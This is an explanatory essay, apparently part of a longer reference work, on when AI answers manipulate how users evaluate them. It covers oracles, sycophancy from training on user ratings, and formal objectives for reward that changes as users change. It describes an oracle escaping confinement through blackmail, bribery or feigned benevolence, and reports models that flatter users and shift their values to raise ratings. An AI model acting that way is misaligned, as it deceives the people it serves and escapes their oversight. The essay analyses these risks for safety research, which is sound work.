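# Manipulation by AI answers that change how users evaluate them

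## How an answer changes the judgment made of it

People judge an answer after reading it, so the answer can influence how they judge it. A clear explanation can win approval for advice that looked wrong a minute earlier, and so can flattery. This matters because developers often train AI systems on such judgments, which rewards answers that raise the judgment whether or not they inform the reader. Researchers in AI safety ask when this kind of influence counts as manipulation, and whether a formal definition could separate it from ordinary learning. The question is clearest for a proposed type of AI system called an oracle.

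### Oracles and their answers

An oracle is an AI system whose only action is to answer questions, so it can affect the world only when someone reads an answer and acts on it. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined this design as a possible way to make very capable AI safer. They saw no strong reason to treat human-level intelligence as a ceiling, and a system far above it would have great power to steer the future by goals that might be flawed. Getting the goals right had proved harder than expected, and restricting what the system can do looked like a more modest task. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted system but would still be potentially dangerous.

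The remaining danger lies in the answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, grant for the sake of argument that engineers have sealed the system off perfectly, so that it can affect the world only through what it writes. It could then still talk its way to more control, by social manipulation, feigned benevolence, blackmail or bribery, or through answers whose side effects lead to its release. Their model of this is very simple. The oracle picks one output from a list, at least one output on the list leads to its release, and release carries the highest reward. A system that maximises reward picks that output. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume the worst about the oracle's abilities on purpose, since nobody knew how easily answers could manipulate people or what precautions users would take. They do mention informal role-playing games in which a person playing the oracle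 often persuaded the "supervisor" to let them out. (Their own remedy includes a "counterfactual oracle", which earns reward only on occasions when nobody reads its answer.)

An AI that manipulates its user in order to escape must have something to gain outside the conversation. Manipulation can also arise when a system's only reward is the rating its user gives. The user has just read the answer when rating it, so an answer that sways the user's judgment in its favor scores well, even if the system has no plan to escape.

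Today's chatbots are in this position whenever developers train them on users' or raters' judgments of what they have just read. Many can also search the web or run code, which makes them more than oracles, but in plain conversation they can only produce text. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a case where such training went wrong. During training, the model writes responses, reward signals score them, and higher-scoring responses become more likely. For an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The small group of users who tried the updated model before launch seemed to like it. But it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within days of launch. OpenAI thought several changes had combined to cause this, and that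 user feedback had probably amplified the shift because it can favour agreeable responses.

Meta ran a more direct test in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained a model to predict which chatbot messages would receive a "Love" reaction, a heart that users leave on roughly one message in a thousand. They used the prediction as a reward alongside helpfulness and safety. In a live trial, the version with the heaviest weight on Love drew 28% more of these reactions than the baseline. When the researchers read the responses, the most visible change was a more positive, bubbly tone. When the training pushed too hard for Love reactions, it produced repeated sign-offs that seem to teach the user nothing, such as "Bye! Sending Love!".

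### Notation, and a definition that fails

A user asks a question q and receives an answer y. The user's evaluative state, θ, is everything in the user that determines how they evaluate the answer. It is θ0 before they read the answer and θ1 after. V(y; θ) is the value that a user in state θ assigns to y, whether as a rating, an approval or a decision to act. The notation is adapted from *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024), where θ stands for a person's whole cognitive state, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. The paper's model covers long interactions in which each action by the AI can change θ, and a single question and answer is one step of such an interaction.

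Since θ1 depends on what the user read, the rating that a developer collects is V(y; θ1(y)). The answer appears in it twice, once as the thing under judgment and once as a cause of the judge's state. Write Δ(y) for the change that reading brings about:

Δ(y) = V(y; θ1(y)) − V(y; θ0)

Now compare two possible answers, y and y′, to the same question. The gap between their ratings splits into two parts:

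[V(y; θ0) − V(y′; θ0)] + [Δ(y) − Δ(y′)]

The left bracket is how much better y is than y′ by the user's original standards. The right bracket is how much more y shifted the user's judgment in its own favor than y′ did. Training on ratings uses only the sum, so it rewards a gain in either bracket equally.

An answer can raise the user's evaluation of it without manipulating them, so a positive Δ(y), meaning that V(y; θ1) exceeds V(y; θ0), is not enough to define manipulation. Suppose a user believes that 2^67 − 1 is prime and asks an oracle to confirm it. The oracle replies that the number equals 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287. The user would have rated "not prime" as wrong beforehand, but rates it as perfect after doing the multiplication. Δ(y) is about as large as it can be, although the oracle has not manipulated the user. A new fact can have the same effect. Someone who would have dismissed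 advice to stop taking a supplement will value it highly after learning that the supplement interferes with their medication.

Requiring a bigger rise in the user's evaluation before an answer counts as manipulative does not help, because the most illuminating answers produce the biggest rises. The definition also misses some manipulation. An answer might contain an error that the user was about to notice, and a compliment might put them off checking. Their evaluation then stays where it was, so Δ(y) is zero and the answer does not count as manipulative. The definition would be even worse as a training rule. If developers penalised an oracle for every positive Δ(y), it would do best by giving answers its users already agreed with, which is close to the sycophancy that led OpenAI to withdraw a model update.

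### What a judgment before reading could be

A second difficulty concerns the term V(y; θ0) itself. The user cannot evaluate y without reading it, and a user who has read it is no longer in θ0. *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (Arrow, 1962) describes a closely related problem in economics. Buyers cannot tell what a piece of information is worth until they have it, and by then they have no need to pay for it. *Arrow's Paradox and Markets for Nonproprietary Information* (Leppälä) states this paradox as the claim that demand for undisclosed information is undefined. V(y; θ0) is similarly undefined for an unread answer until someone says what it should mean, and there are at least three candidate definitions.

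One approach is to let the user fix criteria in advance and then score the answer y against them. Such criteria may only partly match what people go on to reward. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied 1,396 people who had stated how much seven qualities of AI responses mattered to them, including factual accuracy and safety, and had then rated 29,347 responses from 21 models. The data date from late 2023, so the models are old. Among responses to the same prompt, the feature most strongly linked to ratings was length, which the survey had not mentioned. An increase in length of one standard deviation went with a rating 5.6 points higher on a 100-point scale. People who called a quality important did not, on average, give noticeably more weight to text measures designed to capture it, but they did favour models that other participants perceived as strong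 on that quality.

So criteria stated in advance do help predict later ratings. But someone still has to judge whether an answer meets a criterion such as factuality, and that judgment can be influenced too. Participants in the same data perceived longer responses as more factual and informative.

Another candidate is a forecast, the value the user expects the answer to have. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) defines this precisely for a person facing a decision. Once the person has seen a piece of information, its value to them is the expected payoff of the choice they now prefer, minus the expected payoff of the choice they would have made without it, minus any price they paid. Both expected payoffs are calculated using the new information. The value before seeing it is the average of this value over everything the information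 might have turned out to be. But this forecast is a property of the source more than of y, because answers the user could not have told apart beforehand all get the same forecast. The gap between forecast and final rating therefore measures surprise as much as influence.

The value a reader assigns after reading also cannot simply replace the forecast. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh give an example in which a reader puts the chance of an event at 10%. A true claim raises this to 40%, and further true context lowers it to 20%. If the reader's probability estimates are scored with a standard logarithmic rule, the value under their formula is about 0.31 for the claim alone and about 0.04 for the claim with its context. A seller or AI system that is rewarded according to the value the reader perceives therefore does best by leaving out the context.

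The last candidate is a copy of the user who reads under other conditions and reports back. *Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets* (2024) simulates something similar, a marketplace where AI agents inspect information on a buyer's behalf, judge what it is worth, and can then forget it. The buyer has read nothing and so remains in θ0, but the text may affect the agent as it would any other reader. The copy may also give a different number depending on whether it has a week to think, has a fact-checker at hand, or reads the text with the compliments removed. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh add that an agent who inspects only what is on offer can still lack context that would change its valuation.

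### What reading can change

An answer can change how a user judges it in several ways. It can change the user's beliefs about whether it is correct, complete and well supported. It can change the user's standards, meaning what they count as a good answer and how much weight they give each consideration. It can also change their trust in the source, or their mood.

The factorisation changes only the user's beliefs. The user still wants a correct answer, and now knows which answer is correct.

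People's standards often change as they evaluate answers, even when nobody is trying to change them. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), a study of people grading the output of language models, calls this "criteria drift". Participants needed criteria to grade outputs, but they also had to grade some outputs before they could say what their criteria were, and the grading changed the criteria. In *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), a participant scoring medical cases had a criterion for blood loss, noticed while reading that blood loss is more serious in children, and added a criterion for age. *iRULER* (2026) describes people finding logical flaws in their own scoring rubrics once they applied them to real writing. These changes are mostly improvements, so it is implausible that every change of standards is manipulation. They are also a reason not to treat criteria fixed in advance as the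 user's true view.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) provides experimental evidence on trust and mood. In two experiments with 1,604 people in total, participants either read an AI response to an invented personal dilemma or discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot. Some got an AI that affirmed the user's conduct and some got one that did not. Participants rated the affirming responses about 9% higher in quality in both experiments, and they trusted the affirming model more. They were also more convinced that the user, or they themselves, had been in the right, by 62% in the invented dilemmas and 25% in the live conversations. Because trust and beliefs about the conflict both changed, a developer who collected only the quality ratings could not have told which of the two had raised them. Higher trust can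 also be justified, for example when an answer shows its working.

### The job-offer case

The following case is an illustration, invented to hold the numbers still while the route between them varies. A user has two job offers and cares most about salary. An oracle advises taking the lower-paid job. On its own, that recommendation would get 4 out of 10 from this user. After reading the full answer, the user gives it 9. Three different answers could have this effect:

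- (a) The answer gives a decisive fact about commuting: travel to the better-paid job would cost more than the difference in pay.
- (b) The answer gives the same fact, but the system picked it from many because it would please the user. Had another fact promised a higher rating, the system would have given that one.
- (c) The answer says nothing new about either job. It tells the user that a person of such rare talent is above chasing money, and the user comes to care less about salary.

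The ratings are 4 and 9 in every case, so a rule based only on V can't distinguish these answers. Considering the whole of θ1 distinguishes (c), because the user now wants something different from a job, but it doesn't separate (a) from (b). Those two answers may match word for word and leave the user in the same state, differing only in how the system chose them. Whether that difference should count is one of the main disagreements among accounts of manipulation.

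Carroll and colleagues find a related limit in the example of Bob, whose AI system can turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Bob would now want the system never to do this, but after becoming a conspiracy theorist he would want it always to do so. Most people will side with the earlier Bob. But the same influence can look desirable if the story changes and the mathematics stays the same. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the formal structure of a case may sometimes not determine which evaluation should take priority.

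None of the answers about the job offers needs a lie or a threat, which roughly distinguishes manipulation from deception and coercion. Deception causes someone to believe something false. Coercion attaches a penalty to refusal, and it is normally open, because a threat has no effect if the victim doesn't notice it. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's list of an oracle's options, feigned benevolence is a form of deception and blackmail is a form of coercion. Persuasion is the broad term for changing minds by communication, and (a) is an example that hardly anyone would object to. Manipulation is harder to classify. It can use deception, but (b) contains only a true and relevant fact. Some philosophers associate manipulation with covert influence, where the person is unaware of how they are being influenced, and others with influence that bypasses or subverts a person's reasoning. Answer (c) may fit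 only the second account, since the user may recognise the flattery and still end up caring less about salary.

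## Comparing with a judgment the answer has not changed

Most people would say that the flattery in answer (c) led the user astray. One explanation is that the user cared most about salary a minute earlier, and that view seems more their own than the one the compliment produced. On this account, an answer manipulates users when it moves them away from an evaluation with more authority than the one they end up with. The account needs a baseline evaluation to compare against, and people disagree about which one to use.

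Write θ* for the evaluative state that supplies the baseline. An answer y counts as manipulative if it leaves the user further from the baseline than they started:

|V(y; θ1) − V(y; θ*)| > |V(y; θ0) − V(y; θ*)|

The two simplest choices of θ* give absurd results. If θ* is the user's earlier state, θ0, the right-hand side is zero and any change counts as manipulation. A user who checked the factorisation of 2^67 − 1 by multiplying it out would then count as manipulated. If θ* is the later state, θ1, the left-hand side is zero and no answer counts as manipulation. Better candidates are the state the user would have been in had the system said nothing, and the state they would reach after ideal reflection. The earlier and later selves are still worth examining, because common ways of training AI systems come close to serving one or the other.

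### Decisions that can change the person judging them

Carroll and colleagues work out the consequences for an AI that acts over several steps. They start from the Markov decision process, the standard model of sequential choice. It has a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition rule T that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function R that scores every step. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The best policy has the highest expected total reward over a horizon of H steps.

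Their dynamic-reward Markov decision process adds the person's evaluative state to the model. It is the tuple ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩, where Θ is the set of evaluative states the person can reach and each θ in Θ has its own reward function R_θ. The transition rule, T(s_{t+1}, θ_{t+1} | s_t, θ_t, a_t), describes how an action changes both the person and the world. The same step can be worth 10 to the person in one evaluative state and −100 in another.

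A policy is optimal with respect to θ if it maximises the total reward as R_θ scores it. The process is *normatively ambiguous* if no single policy is optimal with respect to every reachable θ. If one policy is optimal for all of them, changing preferences cause no problem. Otherwise the designer needs an overall objective U(ξ), which scores a whole history ξ of states, actions and evaluative states, and choosing U means choosing whose judgment counts. Carroll and colleagues prove that once someone has fixed U, an ordinary decision process can represent the problem, with the history stored in the state. Existing methods can therefore optimise for U, but they can't determine what U should be.

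Carroll and colleagues argue that a designer can't avoid choosing whose judgment counts by treating θ as one more fact about the world and keeping a single reward function that depends on it. In their view, the designer has either implicitly chosen one particular objective, which scores each step by the person's state at that moment, or has not yet made the choice.

### Serving the later self

That objective is *real-time reward*, the sum over all steps of R_{θt}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}). Recommender systems that learn from clicks come close to optimizing it, since a click reflects what the user wants at the time. The objective has some intuitive appeal because the person living through a moment seems well placed to judge it.

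Take Bob again, whose AI system can turn him into a conspiracy theorist. At each step the system either shows him conspiracy material, which puts him in the influenced state, or does nothing, which leaves him in his natural state or returns him to it. His two selves value these actions as follows:

| | AI does nothing | AI shows conspiracies |
|---|---|---|
| Bob in his natural state | 10 | −100 |
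| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Suppose Bob starts in his natural state. If the AI does nothing for H steps, its total reward is 10H. If it shows him conspiracies throughout, it gets −100 on the first step, which natural Bob judges, and 100 on every later step, which the new Bob judges. The total is −100 + 100(H − 1). Over two steps, inaction scores 20 and influence scores 0. Over three steps, inaction scores 30 and influence scores 100, and over ten steps they score 100 and 800. Influence therefore scores higher whenever the horizon exceeds two steps, because natural Bob's objection counts only on the first step.

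The result does not depend on these particular numbers. Carroll and colleagues prove a version of it for deterministic cases with two evaluative states, where the change from one to the other is permanent. If the changed person can get a higher average reward per step than the unchanged person ever could, then causing the change yields more real-time reward whenever the horizon is long enough.

A defender of real-time reward might argue that the numbers are wrong, because if Bob truly dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist, his −100 should grow with the length of the future he stands to lose. Carroll and colleagues point out that this lets natural Bob set his number in response to influenced Bob's. Influenced Bob could then raise his own number to win back the outcome, and the two could keep doing this forever. Adding the two selves' rewards also assumes that 100 means the same to both, which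 philosophers and economists dispute.

*Final reward* gives the later self's judgment even more weight, since it scores every step by the state the person is in at the end. For Bob, a single step is now enough to make influence optimal, because he values the influence at 100 once it has changed him but values inaction at only 10 if he is left unchanged. The attraction of retrospective judgment is that people often understand an experience better afterwards.

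The one-step case is the important one for an oracle, because a single question and answer is one step. A rating collected after reading, V(y; θ1), is a final reward. Carroll and colleagues compare final reward to reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common method of training chatbots on people's comparisons of their answers. A learning process like this is riggable, because the system's own choices can shift the result it should expect. Waiting a week before asking for the rating would let a good mood pass, but it would not undo a changed conviction. Byrnes (2026) remarks in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* that a brainwashed person would by definition be very happy, in hindsight, about the brainwashing. Byrnes therefore thinks that people should judge an interaction before it happens.

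### Serving the earlier self

*Initial reward* does this by scoring every step with R_{θ0}, the person's reward function at the start. A developer approximates this by learning what a user likes at one time and then training a system to provide it over long conversations. Since later changes in the user can't affect the score, the system might seem to have no reason to cause them.

If Bob starts in his natural state, initial reward works well, and the system leaves him alone. If he starts as a conspiracy theorist, the best policy is to keep him one. If he drifted back to his natural state by chance, the system would influence him again, even though he would then object. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. Asking him again every few months may not help, because someone the system has kept in a state may repeat that they want to stay there. Carroll and colleagues also give a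 more realistic example, a therapy chatbot trained on what its user, Charlie, currently endorses. If Charlie endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot will probably encourage them, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

Maximising reward as a person initially judges it can also push them out of the state in which they judge that way. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with the writer's curse, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate living as one. He isn't pursuing the ambition, though his AI assistant could motivate him to. A system that maximises reward by his initial judgment will turn him into a poet and keep encouraging him, even though the Derek who lives that way loses 10 units of reward per step. Similar examples can make the later self's loss arbitrarily large.

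We shouldn't automatically trust either a person's earlier judgment or their later one, because they may have been ignorant or stuck in their views before, and the influence in question may have produced the later judgment.

### Eight objectives, each with a failure

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. The table shows the best policy under each objective for Bob, who starts out opposed to conspiracies, and for Derek, who starts out ambitious. Where several policies tie for best, the table lists the least desirable one, as Carroll and colleagues do.

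| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Bob | Derek | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each step | Influence, if H > 2 | Do nothing | Pays for making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Influence | Push him into poetry, stop at the last step | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Do nothing | Push him into poetry | Locks in early views and can leave the later self miserable |
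| Natural-shifts reward | The person as they would have been at each step if the AI had done nothing | Do nothing | Push him into poetry | Gives up on helping people improve, and can still favor bad influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, but only policies that leave their evaluative state on its natural course are allowed | Do nothing | Do nothing | Rules out good influence, and often leaves only inaction |
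| Myopic reward | The person now, for the next step only | Do nothing | Push him into poetry | Makes the system less capable, and some influence pays within one step |
| Privileged reward | One state θ* that the designer picks as correct | Depends on θ* | Depends on θ* | Someone has to justify θ*, and serving it can still move the person away from it |
| ParetoUD | Every state the person can reach | Do nothing | Do nothing | Often leaves only inaction |

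No choice of how far ahead a system looks removes its incentive to influence users in every case. Myopic reward seems well suited to an oracle, which can answer each question as if no other would follow, and it rules out influence that takes many steps to achieve or to produce reward. But it still allows clickbait, which readers value when it appears but which damages their trust later. In the clickbait example of Carroll and colleagues, a system that looks further ahead avoids clickbait because it takes the lost trust into account, whereas in Bob's case looking further ahead makes influence worthwhile.

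ParetoUD is their own proposal, and the only one of the eight that asks every self. A policy π is *unambiguously desirable* if each reachable θ expects it to do at least as well as inaction:

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for all θ in Θ

Here EU_θ is the expected total reward under R_θ, and π_noop is the policy of always doing nothing. From the policies that pass, ParetoUD selects one for which no other passing policy would make some self better off without making another worse off. This permits influence when all the selves agree that it helps. For example, a patient might welcome treatment for a phobia both before and after losing it. Each of the other seven objectives can favor a policy that some self considers worse than having no AI.

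The drawback of this rule is that one dissenting self can block everything. Natural Bob blocks the conspiracy material, as he should, but conspiracy-theorist Bob could also block an attempt to talk him out of his theories. Applied to an oracle, the rule would forbid many honest corrections, because many people would rather not hear that they are wrong. Carroll and colleagues suggest that when inaction is the only option that passes, designers should ask whether to build the system at all. This advice is reasonable for a persuasive recommender but much less reasonable for an encyclopedia.

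### The same numbers with the opposite verdict

Carroll and colleagues argue against hoping for a ninth objective that gets every case right. In their example, an AI personal trainer can nudge a tired Diana to exercise, which makes her energetic, or do nothing, which leaves her tired. When tired, she values a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. When energetic, she values a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100, and she wants the nudges even on days when she will be too tired to welcome them.

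The numbers and transitions here are the same as Bob's, yet many people side with Bob's natural self and Diana's energetic self. If they are right, any objective that depends only on the mathematical structure must be wrong about at least one of the cases, because it leads to the same advice in both. A designer who could tell the cases apart could choose a different objective for each, but a general-purpose AI is used in many situations that nobody has labelled in advance.

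An obvious objection is that the model leaves out important facts, such as that conspiracy theories are mostly false and exercise is mostly healthy. Carroll and colleagues accept that the argument relies partly on an incomplete description, but they doubt that anyone could get all the relevant information from people in the form of rewards. The argument seems right about models in which θ mixes beliefs with preferences. It is weaker against a model that separates them, because Bob's new preference might rest on beliefs that a fact-checker could refute, while Diana's need not. Carroll and colleagues themselves mention an objective that judges each step as the person would with correct beliefs.

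### If the system had said nothing

Another candidate baseline is the evaluation the user would have made if the system had not answered. This differs from the user's earlier evaluation because people change anyway. Someone who would have lost interest in a job by Friday was not manipulated merely because they lost interest after reading an answer on Thursday.

Carroll and colleagues use the same comparison to define influence. The *natural reward evolution* is the probability distribution over sequences of evaluative states under π_noop, and a policy influences the person if it produces a different distribution. An objective creates an incentive to influence if every optimal policy for it influences the person. These definitions apply to both good and bad influence. They also include side effects, which are changes in the person that don't raise the score.

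Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, turns the comparison into a rule for AI systems in the essay *Formal (Faux) Corrigibility* (2024). A corrigible AI helps the people in charge of it to correct it or shut it down. *corrigibility should be an ais only goal* (2024), a blog post on his work, summarises his formula for this as empowerment times low impact. An AI that may change what people want could make them look powerful by persuading them to want whatever they already have. To prevent this, Harms would penalise any difference between a person's values and what those values would have been if the AI had done nothing. He admits he does not know how to separate manipulation from good counsel formally, so the penalty applies to both. He regards this as a stopgap and a bad choice, because it would discourage even conversations "as benign as talking about the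 history of philosophy".

Byrnes, who doubts that manipulation has a neutral definition, thinks Harms understates the drawback of penalizing changes to what people want, because plain facts also cause such changes. If so, the penalty would also discourage informing people, and an oracle under it would do best to return a blank page.

Harms replied in the comments that the penalty concerns terminal values, the things a person wants for their own sake, and not plans for getting them. The AI may tell him that a store is closed, which will stop him wanting to go there, but it should not change how much he cares about pigs by telling him intense stories about their suffering. In another of his examples, he is driving home when he learns that an accident has closed the road. He takes a detour, but he judges outcomes just as he did before. Byrnes then added a note to the post saying that the objection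 might be overstated. He still considers the distinction too abstract to install as a motive in the type of brain-like AI he studies.

The reply preserves much of an oracle's usefulness. If θ divides into beliefs and values, and the rule penalises only changes in values, it allows the factorisation, a drug warning and a correction about which store is open. But it can be hard to tell whether a belief or a value has changed, because the same answer can lead to the same behaviour either way. Suppose an oracle truthfully tells a user that pigs feel pain, and the user stops eating pork. If the user already objected to causing pain, only a belief has changed. If they had never minded pain in animals and now do, a value has changed.

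People's values may not be separate enough from their beliefs for the question always to have an answer. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) contrasts us with an imaginary robot whose goal of making paperclips is written in a "utility function slot". One could teach this robot any number of facts and then check the slot, but human beliefs, values and habits of thought are mixed together. The difficulty also arises in practice. Carroll and colleagues report that current methods for learning what people want also pick up their moods, biases and mistaken beliefs, and cannot cleanly separate these from preferences.

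The judgment a user would reach if the oracle stayed silent is also not necessarily a good one. The user may go on to fall for a swindle, or for the same advice from a less scrupulous source. A timely warning that made the user permanently less trusting of strangers would still count as a departure from that baseline. Harms allows one exception to his rule about the pigs, for a story that offsets some other pressure and so keeps the user closer to where inaction would have left them. The AI may then steer the user toward the baseline, so it matters a good deal whether the user would want to end up there.

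This baseline has a practical advantage for oracles, which can return no answer. A recommender system has to show something, so in the clickbait example Carroll and colleagues had to count ordinary news as doing nothing, a choice they call somewhat arbitrary. Predicting what the user would think without an answer is harder, since it depends on whether they ask a friend, a search engine or another AI. In an October 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, Harms noted that essentially no empirical work had followed his wider proposal, with no benchmarks or training runs to test it.

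### Later selves that the user would trust

The objection to relying on the later self's judgment was that a single answer can produce that later self. Two suggestions in the discussion of Byrnes's post are meant to remove this weakness while keeping the later self's advantages.

One proposal is to consult many of the user's possible later selves at once. A comment under Byrnes's post attributes the idea to the theory team at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), though the commenter has low confidence in the details. The AI takes an action only if the user's possible long-term selves, across all the actions it could have taken, like that action on the whole. Suppose the AI could show an advertisement so persuasive that anyone who saw it would be glad of a world full of paperclips. The self who saw it would approve, but most of the other selves never saw it. They can ask an honest AI what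 the world looks like after the advertisement is shown, learn that it is full of paperclips, and vote against showing it.

The comment gives a subtler numerical example, in which an AI can give a user a long series of experiences that each shift how much they value cats relative to dogs. The shift at step t is either +1/2^t or −1/2^t, so early experiences matter most and the order affects where the user ends up. If the AI considers both directions equally likely at every step, the user's possible later selves are spread evenly between one unit below their present position and one unit above it. Most reasonable ways of combining these selves leave the user where they began, so the AI can't exploit its control of the order. If there is instead only one experience, which shifts the user one unit toward cats, the result depends on the weight given to selves who have it. Weighting selves with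 and without the experience equally gives a shift of half a unit.

The method depends heavily on those weights. Somebody has to say how likely each action is in advance and how to combine the judgments of selves who disagree, including whether to ignore those with crazy beliefs. The comment's author guesses that the method would produce garbage with extremely capable systems if it deferred only to future humans. It might do better if people could hand the judgment to an AI they had good reason to trust.

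The other suggestion, from Abram Demski, is to ask which changes of mind a person expects to defer to. Demski builds on the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's reflection principle, under which people ordinarily treat their future opinions as better informed than their present ones, except for opinions they will hold when drunk or after being gaslit. Demski calls a change of opinion legitimate if it respects this principle. Many people avoid heroin although they know they would enjoy it and want more, because they don't regard that change as legitimate, and they could avoid a manipulative AI for the same reason. The user's present judgment then determines which future judgments to trust, while still allowing their opinions to change. But Demski uses "legitimate" as a convenient term for the distinction, and expects explaining what makes a change legitimate to be as complicated as human values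 are.

### The judgment after ideal reflection

The most ambitious baseline is what the user would conclude with unlimited time and good conditions for thinking. By this standard, an AI counsels users when it moves them toward that conclusion and manipulates them when it pushes them away from it. Byrnes thinks this baseline is worth taking seriously, but he has no idea how one would train an AI to have such an abstract aim.

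This baseline is appealing because it allows for a user who is wrong before reading an answer and wrong in a different way afterwards. It also covers more than missing facts. Carlsmith describes a woman who feels passionate about a cause but would reject the feeling if she knew that it came from wanting to impress a friend. Another of his characters is about to buy a $10,000 piano, but would donate the money instead if he vividly imagined the lives it could save. In both cases, it seems natural to say that reflection would reveal what the person really cares about, and that an answer that helped them see it would benefit them.

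Reflection may not have a definite result. Carlsmith discusses problems with the theory that something is good for you because an idealised version of you would favor it, and these problems carry over directly to a test for manipulation. A version of you with full information could be very different from you. Carlsmith imagines "galaxy Joe", a descendant of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, whose ideal world contains patterns of light bouncing between tiny mirrors. Galaxy Joe can't explain the appeal to the present Joe, except to say that it is somewhat like happiness. The present Joe would prefer puppies playing in the grass. If he rejects galaxy Joe's ideal, he may be missing something precious, or he may just be refusing to defer to a being that is alien to him.

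Another difficulty is that someone's values can depend on the order of their experiences, such as which book they read first or which person they met first. It isn't obvious that these differences would disappear if they eventually learned everything. Information also doesn't determine how to weigh one intrinsic value against another.

The baseline also doesn't clearly separate corrupting readers from enlightening them, which is the distinction it should explain. Suppose a novel contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns altruists into egoists, and an altruist learns that it would do this to them. If ideal reflection includes reading the novel, its result is egoism, and an answer recommending the book moves the reader toward the baseline. If ideal reflection leaves the novel out, someone must already have decided that the book corrupts its readers rather than enlightening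 them. Carlsmith considers testing whether the persuasion would have worked whatever its content, since a speaker who can convince you of anything deserves suspicion. But people also become attached to whatever town they grew up in, which few would call brainwashing, and some dangerous ideas might persuade people because of their content.

Letting people choose their own method of reflection does not remove the problem. They may have conflicting views about method, and they may choose badly, for example by picking a procedure that protects their current beliefs from challenge. Asking which method they would choose after reflecting well is circular, because it assumes a standard for reflecting well. A method is no safer if people endorse it after using it, because someone who brainwashed people into loving paperclips could probably also make them grateful for the brainwashing.

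The idea is still worth keeping because different methods may converge, at least for many questions, and because partial agreement is often enough. For example, Carlsmith thinks it unlikely that many of his idealised selves would devote themselves to eating bricks, and an oracle that persuaded a user to do so would be moving the user away from nearly all of their idealised selves. The baseline helps far less with a question like how much to care about money, where thoughtful people seem likely to go on disagreeing.

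### A judgment that no further argument would move

Nobody can observe ideal reflection, so a training method needs a target it can approximate. *AI safety via market making* (Hubinger, 2020) proposes a procedure with two models and a human. Given a question, one model predicts what the human will think at the end of the procedure. The other, an adversary, looks for text that would move the human's view as far as possible from that prediction.

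Suppose the question is whether a bridge design is safe. The predictor forecasts that the human will end up 70% confident. The adversary points out an error in the calculations, and the human's confidence falls to 20%. With training, the predictor learns to anticipate this objection and forecasts 20%. The adversary then does better by showing that the error is harmless, if it is, and the predictor has to anticipate that too. The process settles when nothing the adversary can say would move the human away from the forecast. The forecast is then like a market price that already reflects what traders know, which explains the name.

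This baseline has an advantage over a single rating. If an answer wins approval by leaving out an awkward fact, the adversary gains by supplying it, so the approval will not last. The same is true of flattery when pointing it out would change the human's mind. *From Competition to Coordination* (2025) applies market making to groups of language models as an alternative to debate, in which AIs argue opposing sides. It presents the method as a way to replace a contest of persuasion with an equilibrium of incentives, and suggests that agents without access to past information could not carry out long-term manipulation.

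The adversary is still rewarded for changing the human's mind, whether it does so with a trick or a proof. The method relies on a later message exposing the trick and on the human still being able to take it in. If some text attaches people to a view so firmly that nothing afterwards can shift them, the predictor will learn to forecast that view. Carlsmith raises the same possibility for ideal reflection, where every version of him on the way to full information might come to hold the same wrong idea. The human's judgment may also never settle, if a clever enough adversary can always find something more to say that changes it. A stable judgment is therefore good evidence that simple tricks and omissions didn't mislead the user, but weaker evidence that the user ought to trust it.

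### Verdicts on the job offers

In the job-offer case, all three answers raise the user's rating of the advice from 4 to 9. All three count as manipulation if the baseline is the user's earlier self, including the plain fact about commuting in (a), but none does if the baseline is the later self.

The silent baseline depends on what the user would have found out alone. If they would have learned nothing, their rating would have stayed at 4, and all three answers again count as manipulation. If they would have worked out the cost of travel before deciding, their rating would have risen to 9 anyway, and none of the answers counts as manipulation, not even the flattery in (c). Harms's version gives a more sensible result because it compares values instead of ratings. After (a) or (b), the user still wants to be better off financially and has learned which job achieves that. After (c), they care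 less about money than they otherwise would have, so the penalty applies.

Both (a) and (b) pass the ideal reflection test, since a well-informed user would know about the commute and rate the advice highly. If the test compares only ratings, (c) passes too, because the flattered user approves of the job that a well-informed user would choose, although for the wrong reason. A test that compares the user's whole evaluative state could still flag (c), but only if the user would still care as much about salary after reflection. Many people decide on reflection that they have cared too much about money, and for them the compliment would have hastened a change they would have endorsed. Market making gives a similar result, since the adversary could point out the flattery, which might lower the rating, and then mention the commute, which would raise it again.

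No choice of baseline distinguishes (a) from (b), because both can leave the user in the same state. Someone who thinks (b) wrongs the user has to look instead at how the system chose the fact.

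## Asking why the system chose that answer

On another view of manipulation, the same words can inform or manipulate, depending on whether the speaker chose them for their effect on the listener's evaluation. People often judge each other this way. Two pharmacists might both mention that a cheap drug causes drowsiness, one because the customer drives for a living and the other to sell a more expensive drug. Many customers would resent only the second pharmacist if they learned the reasons.

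### Petrov's breakfast

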